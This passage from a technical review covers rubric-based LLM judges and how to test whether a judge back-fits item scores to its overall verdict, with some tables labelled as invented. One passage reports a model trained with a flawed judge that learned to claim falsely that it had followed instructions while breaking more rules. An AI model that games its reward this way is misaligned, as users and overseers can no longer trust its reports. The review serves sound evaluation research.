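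The programs have drawbacks. The teacher used one in 58.9% of its scoring runs, and 29.1% of these calls failed. Code alone also can't establish whether a storage time is safe.

Yu and colleagues extend code checks to some factual criteria with a method called RLR³. For a criterion with a known answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and code compares the two. For the rice answer, the model would extract the storage time and code would compare it with official food-safety advice. Smooth prose is unlikely to raise the score, and the model can't copy the correct time by mistake. When a criterion needs judgment, the model sees a written reference but not the image, so it can't work out the answer there and credit the response with it.

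To test these restrictions, the researchers created 1,000 faulty responses and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit:

| Version of the judge | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Correct answer visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
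| No code check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

The differences are modest, but measuring accuracy on ordinary responses would not have revealed them. They also matter more in training than in a single test, because reinforcement learning can reward the same mistake thousands of times. Hiding information requires someone to supply a correct answer for each checkable criterion, which isn't possible for a criterion like tone.

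Isolated scoring also hides information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that scoring criteria in separate calls was more accurate than scoring them jointly in seven of eight settings. This approach needs one call per criterion, whereas SARA does the work of separation only once, during training.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use quotations as evidence. Their method, RULERS, has a language model turn a rubric into a detailed checklist. Software then locks the checklist and stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) that would reveal any later change, so the judge applies the same version to every response. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. Software checks whatever evidence it can against the text. A calibration step then fits the results to human overall scores.

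The researchers removed one part at a time, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scores measure agreement with human overall scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Version | Argumentative essays | Summaries | Language learners' essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| No locked checklist | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| No cited evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
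| No alignment with human score distribution | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, which is within the uncertainty of each comparison. These results are for overall scores, so they don't show that individual item scores became more accurate. Verifying a quotation shows only that the words appear in the response. The rice judge could quote the wrong storage time and still give it a 7, although a reader who saw the quotation beside the score could quickly spot the mistake.

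### Computing the total in code

All three systems calculate the total with a formula, so the judge never states a verdict that its item scores have to match. ReVeR separates hard rules, which score 0 or 1, from principles, which score 0 to 100:

total = number of hard rules met + average principle score / 101

The second part is always below 1, so good style can't make up for a broken rule. In the college example, response A met three of the four hard rules and scored 10 on the only principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101, or 3.10. Response B met two and scored 0, for a total of 2.00. RLR³ is stricter and gives no reward if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

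Such formulas prevent a strong score on tone from hiding a dangerous error, but they also make scoring mistakes on the most important items distort the result more. If the right storage time is a hard rule, wrongly marking it as met adds a full point that no low score on a principle can cancel.

RULERS fits its formula to up to 200 responses with human overall scores. The judge stays frozen, so those human scores can change the total but not the item scores. Calibration doesn't explain all of the method's advantage. When Hong and colleagues calibrated a judge that gave only one overall score, its agreement on argumentative essays reached 0.541, compared with 0.708 for RULERS. But on summaries, the single-score judge did better when there were only 100 examples (0.374 against 0.339). The calibrated formula also contains squares and products of the scores, which makes it harder to explain how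 one item affected the total.

### Whether a better judge trains a better model

Liu and Wang compared ReVeR with two 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges trained on preferences. They measured how often each judge chose the preferred response, how closely its criteria matched those written by experts, and how well it worked for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained that model with either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

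| Judge | Preference accuracy | Match with expert criteria, chat | Match with expert criteria, instructions | Model after DPO | Model after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 63.9% | 22.8 | 32.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 66.3% | 23.6 | 34.9 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 68.1% | 32.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, criteria writer also trained by reinforcement | 69.1% | 27.0 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

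The model scored 53.9 before training. ReVeR gained its advantage mainly on tasks with precise instructions, and did worse than both pairwise judges at recognising whether a response stayed on topic. It also started from a newer base model than Xu, Liu and colleagues' judge, so the table can't separate the effects of the interpreter, the blind labels and the base model. But imitation contributed a lot, since the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored only 57.0% in preference accuracy with the same procedure.

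The last two rows show why Liu and Wang treat rubric fidelity, preference accuracy and usefulness in training as separate properties. Reinforcement learning raised preference accuracy by 1 point but made the criteria less like the experts'. The reward was zero whenever two responses tied, and graded principles break ties that yes-or-no rules leave. The model therefore learned to write more principles about general qualities such as accuracy and dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The principles were often unreliable. On the instruction-following part of one benchmark, the imitation-only system was right in 75.8% of pairs that hard rules decided but only 43.4% of those that principles decided.

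Xu, Liu and colleagues' judge had the higher preference accuracy of the two pairwise judges, but it produced the worst model when used for GRPO training. That model learned to claim that it had followed instructions. On one benchmark, 56 of its 541 answers ended with an explicit claim of compliance, compared with 1 before training. On another, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. It was apparently earning credit for compliance it lacked, much as the rice chatbot earns credit for accuracy it lacks.

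Rubric fidelity here concerns the choice of criteria. A judge could use the same criteria as the experts and still score them all wrongly, so a developer also needs to measure item accuracy.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared true-or-false item scores with ratings from 0 to 10. (The paper calls these item scores verdicts.) Using the ratings in training produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false answers in all four settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings.

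True-or-false answers agreed with their written critiques more often than finer ratings did in seven of eight settings. The likely advantage of finer ratings is that they produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. The models being trained had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the gains were often small.

The same study varied whether the judge wrote the score or the critique first. The two agreed more often in seven of eight settings when the score came first, even though the written critique then could not have influenced the score. A developer who picked a format for its consistency could end up with better explanations of scores the judge had already chosen.

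*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes a similar mismatch in which one checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better models. Low preference accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a judge with separate item scores.

### When decomposition makes a judge less accurate

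Asking a judge to break its assessment into parts can also lead it to overlook things. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The judges either listed the answer's claims and checked each one, listed the reference's claims and looked for them in the answer, or assessed the answer as a whole using a short rubric. All three methods used the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions.

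GPT-4.1's results on 400 answers from each of two datasets were:

| Method | Accuracy when the faults were false claims | Accuracy when the faults were omissions | Average tokens in the omissions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the answer's claims | 97.8% | 56.5% | 475 |
| Assess the answer as a whole | 96.8% | 72.0% | 410 |
| List the reference's claims | 97.3% | 93.3% | 526 |

The other judges showed the same pattern on omissions. A judge that lists only what an answer contains has no item for what the answer leaves out. For example, if an answer about rice never mentions reheating, every claim it does make can still pass. In a smaller test, adding an explicit request to consider completeness did not close the gap.

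The study is weaker evidence about whether building a verdict from parts helps, because the judges were asked to write the verdict before the lists of claims. The verdict could not have depended on those lists unless the judge had worked through the claims beforehand. The judges also split up claims instead of scoring separate qualities such as clarity and tone.

The ranking also depended on how strict the labels were about omissions. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ones as fully supported. By those labels, all three judges tested did slightly better when they listed the answer's claims than when they assessed the answer as a whole. Listing the reference's claims was the worst method.

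## Comparing judges trained with and without the constraint

To find out whether a coherence constraint makes a particular judge back-fit its item scores, a developer can train several copies of the judge that differ only in how training treats the item scores, then test them on responses for which faithful decomposition and back-fitting predict different scores.

### Four ways to train the same judge

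All four copies start from the same base model, train on the same responses, and give item scores followed by a verdict:

| Judge | Verdict labels | Coherence constraint | Human item labels | Can training on verdicts change the item scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Item-labelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked | Yes | Yes | No | No |

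The constraint's effect is the difference between the constrained and verdict-only judges. Comparing the constrained judge with the untrained model would mix that effect with any harm from training on the verdict labels. The item-labelled judge shows whether item labels prevent the damage. A fifth copy of the model, trained with item labels but no constraint, would show whether the constraint still does harm when the items have labels.

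In the blocked judge, a frozen copy of the base model writes the item scores, and training changes only the model that writes the verdict. The judge can therefore satisfy the constraint only by changing its verdict, and its item scores serve as a baseline. A blocked model can still give good final answers. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) kept the final labels from influencing the concepts in one version of its bird classifier, which identified 73.75% of species, compared with 69.87% for an ordinary sequential model.

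The closest precedent for the whole comparison is a small experiment in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). Its classifiers learned two yes-or-no concepts and predicted whether at least one was true. When the final label could not affect the concepts, the first concept's scores mostly followed its true value. In a jointly trained model that gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01, those scores strongly predicted the final label and the other concept. The final label came from the concepts, so the experiment did not need a coherence constraint.

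### Choosing responses that separate the explanations

If an answer deserves 8 on every criterion and makes an overall impression of 8, faithful scoring, back-fitting and halo all produce four 8s. Responses of similar quality on every criterion therefore can't show which process produced the scores. The best test cases make a strong overall impression but have one definite flaw that is easy to miss, like the smooth rice answer with the wrong storage time.

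*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a way to produce such cases in bulk. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer, and a separate call rated the flaw's subtlety from 1 to 5. GPT-4o retried flaws rated below 4 up to three times, but 431 of 2,092 never reached 4. It then rewrote the flawed answer to be more formal and authoritative without changing any facts, and made another version twice as long. A developer can use these versions to vary the impression an answer makes while keeping its flaw the same.

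The subtlety ratings only weakly predicted which cases judges found difficult (a rank correlation of −0.115), so the developer should also check the cases with the base model. In a good case, the model gives a high verdict when asked only for a verdict, but scores the flawed criterion correctly when asked about that criterion alone. If it can't score the criterion correctly alone, a 7 for accuracy may just mean that the judge doesn't know how long rice keeps. The developer should select the cases before training and, because some will pass by luck, use fresh calls for the experiment.

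The test also needs the opposite case, such as a curt, badly formatted answer that gets all the facts right, to distinguish back-fitting from general leniency.

Items can be made to vary independently, as in Zhu's science answers, which each contained a random selection of the ten claims on a checklist. Similar sentences with different content replaced about 65% of the missing claims. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims but rejected 0.1% of those present. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for met and unmet criteria, because back-fitting to a high verdict would mostly affect the unmet ones.

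### Published human item labels

Several public datasets with human item labels could supply more test cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* draws 5,003 cases from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, medical conversations and language learners' essays. On the six datasets with graded scores from several raters, one rater matched the rounded average of the others 51.4% to 72.6% of the time, depending on the dataset. On another dataset, always guessing the same level was right 60.0% of the time, so developers should compare a judge's item accuracy with the accuracy of such simple guesses.

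*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* provides 2,458 yes-or-no labels for research reports and transcripts of coding agents. Two groups labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4%. *DRBench Pro* (2026) has 3,695 three-level labels for research reports. Its first two annotators had a kappa of 0.841 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). *RubricEval* (2026) has a human-labelled set of 506 cases, drawn from those on which AI judges disagreed.

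Some item labels that look suitable come from a model. For example, GPT-4o produced the 25,008 labels in Xie and colleagues' PointRubric dataset, so testing judges against them would measure the judges' agreement with GPT-4o.

### Four outcome measures

Let s be the judge's item scores, h the human ones and w the weights. The simplest measure is

item accuracy = number of items with |s − h| ≤ 1 / number of items

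For yes-or-no items, only an exact match counts. The next measure also uses u, the verdict that the untrained model gives when asked for nothing else:

shift towards the verdict = Σ(w·s − w·h)(u − w·h) / Σ(u − w·h)²

The sums run over all test responses. The result is 0 if the judge's totals match the human totals and 1 if they match u. Using the same u for all four judges makes their results comparable. As in the isolation test, errors shared by both brackets can inflate the result, so it is best to use a different person's scores in each bracket, in both the top and bottom of the formula.

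For edits that damage one quality, k, let dᵢ be the average change in item i, minus its average change after harmless rewording. Then

share on the right criterion = |d_k| / (|d₁| + … + |dₙ|)

Averaging before taking absolute values lets random changes cancel out. When the auditor put a dangerous storage time into the correct rice answer, the share was 100% for the faithful judge, 40% for back-fitting with the smallest adjustment and 25% for halo. Some edits damage two qualities, so the developer should calculate the same share for the human scores.

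The last measure compares item scores under two sets of weights, w and w′:

response to weights = average |s(w) − s(w′)| − average |s(w) − s(w) repeated|

The subtraction removes ordinary variation between calls. In the rice example, raising clarity's weight to 0.7 changes the back-fitted scores by 2.0 points on average.

Item accuracy is not enough, since Debole and colleagues warn that even accurate concepts can leak information about the label. Low leakage can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one classifier's concepts carried almost no extra information about the label (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model) because the classifier predicted the label from the image instead. The blocked judge could similarly score items well without using those scores in its verdict. The developer should therefore also report verdict accuracy and the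 average gap between the verdict and the weighted total.

### Reading the results

The table below gives invented results for smooth answers with a hidden flaw. The four rows for the constrained judge are alternative outcomes, and a real experiment would produce only one. The easily checked items are accuracy (giving the right storage time) and completeness (explaining reheating), and the vague items are clarity and tone.

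| Judge (invented illustration) | Accuracy, easily checked items | Accuracy, vague items | Shift towards the verdict | Share on the right criterion | Response to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 85% | 0.0 |
| Verdict-only | 77% | 66% | 0.20 | 75% | 0.0 |
| Constrained, if faithful | 82% | 70% | 0.08 | 87% | 0.0 |
| Constrained, if back-fitting | 60% | 55% | 0.80 | 45% | 1.6 |
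| Constrained, if halo | 61% | 54% | 0.80 | 30% | 0.0 |
| Constrained, if mixed | 79% | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Item-labelled | 88% | 78% | 0.05 | 92% | 0.0 |

The blocked judge still shows some shift because the untrained model already has a slight halo effect. The verdict-only judge does a little worse on every measure except the response to weights, so training on verdict labels does some harm even without the constraint.

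If the decomposition is faithful, the constrained judge scores items better than the verdict-only judge, and the agreement comes from better verdicts. Back-fitting and halo produce almost the same accuracy and the same shift, but only back-fitting makes the item scores depend on the weights. Scoring each criterion separately may help if the constraint increases halo, but if it causes back-fitting, the developer needs to change the reward or the labels.

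In the mixed outcome, scores on easily checked items stay accurate, while scores on vague items change to close part of the gap with the verdict. The smooth rice answer keeps its 3 for accuracy and 6 for completeness, which contribute 3.0 points. Even if clarity and tone both rise to 10, the total reaches only 6.0, so a verdict of 8 must still fall by 2 points to match. The shift for this answer can't exceed a third. An auditor could rely on this judge's accuracy score but not on its clarity score. Averaging all the items would give 64.5% and hide that difference.

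The comparison may give a mixed result, because scores on vague criteria are harder to show wrong. When Xie and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o's item labels, the disagreements were mostly about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* removed subjective criteria from its dataset, so a developer who used only that dataset could mistake a mixed result for a faithful one.

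The item-labelled judge does best here, but this doesn't prove that the constraint is harmless when the items have labels, because the fifth copy might have done better.

### How many cases and training runs

Suppose the verdict-only judge scores 80% of items correctly and the constrained judge 75%. Both score the same items, so only those that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. If q is the share of such items and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number needed is

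n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If the verdict-only judge alone is right on 11.5% of items and the constrained judge alone is right on 6.5%, q is 0.18 and n is about 560. If the judges' errors were unrelated, q would be 0.35 and n about 1,090.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an equivalent formula and warns against adapting the output of a calculator for unpaired samples. In one example, this shortcut gave 515 cases when 1,028 were needed. The developer won't know q in advance, but *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how to estimate it partway through a clinical trial without revealing which treatment is ahead.

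Repeated calls reduce the number of items needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates lasting differences between two models, ω², from random variation in each model's answers, σ². With K calls per item,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

In the example, the variance q − δ² is 0.1775. If 0.09 of that is random variation between calls, scoring each item four times reduces n from about 560 to about 345. Each further call reduces n by less, and n can't fall below about 275.

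But items from the same response are not independent. If the differences between judges have a correlation of 0.2 within a response, using four items per response multiplies the number of items required by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, from 560 to about 900. When this correlation is high, repeats can add very little information. With 13 repeats per task in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the corresponding factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and at the upper end 13 repeats gave little more information than one.

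None of this accounts for random variation in training. Suppose the difference between the judges varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting a 5-point difference requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, which a single pair of runs can't achieve with any number of test items. Six pairs reduce the error from training to 3/√6, or 1.2 points. About 610 items, each scored once in every run, would then be enough if the items were independent. The true requirement is a little higher because six pairs give only a rough estimate of this variation.

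*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that four matched runs can't give a significant result in a two-sided sign test even if they all agree, because the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. With six runs, the probability falls to 0.03.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples the training runs and the test items with replacement, keeping paired runs together, and recalculates the difference each time. If the developer plans three comparisons among the four judges, dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm by three raises the number of items needed by about a third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that tests all the models together.

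### Ways to be misled

The people who labelled the items may have back-fitted their labels, as Sadler's markers did with criterion levels. The experiment would then count a back-fitted 7 for the smooth rice answer's accuracy as correct and an honest 3 as wrong, and could rank the judges in the wrong order. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the developer knows that the storage time is wrong. For other items, *DRBench Pro* had two annotators work without seeing each other's labels or any AI judge's verdicts, and a third settle disagreements. An annotator's general impression of the report can still influence their labels, so giving each criterion to a different person would be safer.

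Test cases may also resemble the training data too closely. The item-labelled judge could learn that smooth answers about food often contain a wrong storage time, and mark them down without checking. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reduces this kind of risk by keeping all the items from one article or conversation on the same side of the split between development and evaluation. It also extracted the human labels for the evaluation items only after fixing the design. Splitting by source won't help if the same kind of flaw appears on both sides, so the developer should keep at least one kind of flaw, such as a mistaken unit, out of training.

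Finally, the constraint may be too weak to matter. If the constrained and verdict-only judges get similar results, the developer should check how much the constraint reduced the average gap between verdict and total. If the gap fell only from 1.5 points to 1.4, the comparison barely tested the constraint. If the gap was already close to zero without the constraint, as Liao and colleagues' results suggest it might be, even a strong constraint would have little to correct. Training with several constraint strengths would help distinguish a harmless constraint from an inactive one.

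*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The method it adapts also included cases with a known effect and fixed in advance how small a difference would count as none. For a judge, the known-effect case could be an extra copy that the developer deliberately trains to fit its item scores to a verdict supplied in the prompt. If the four measures do not detect back-fitting in that copy, a good result for the constrained judge is very weak evidence that it does not back-fit.
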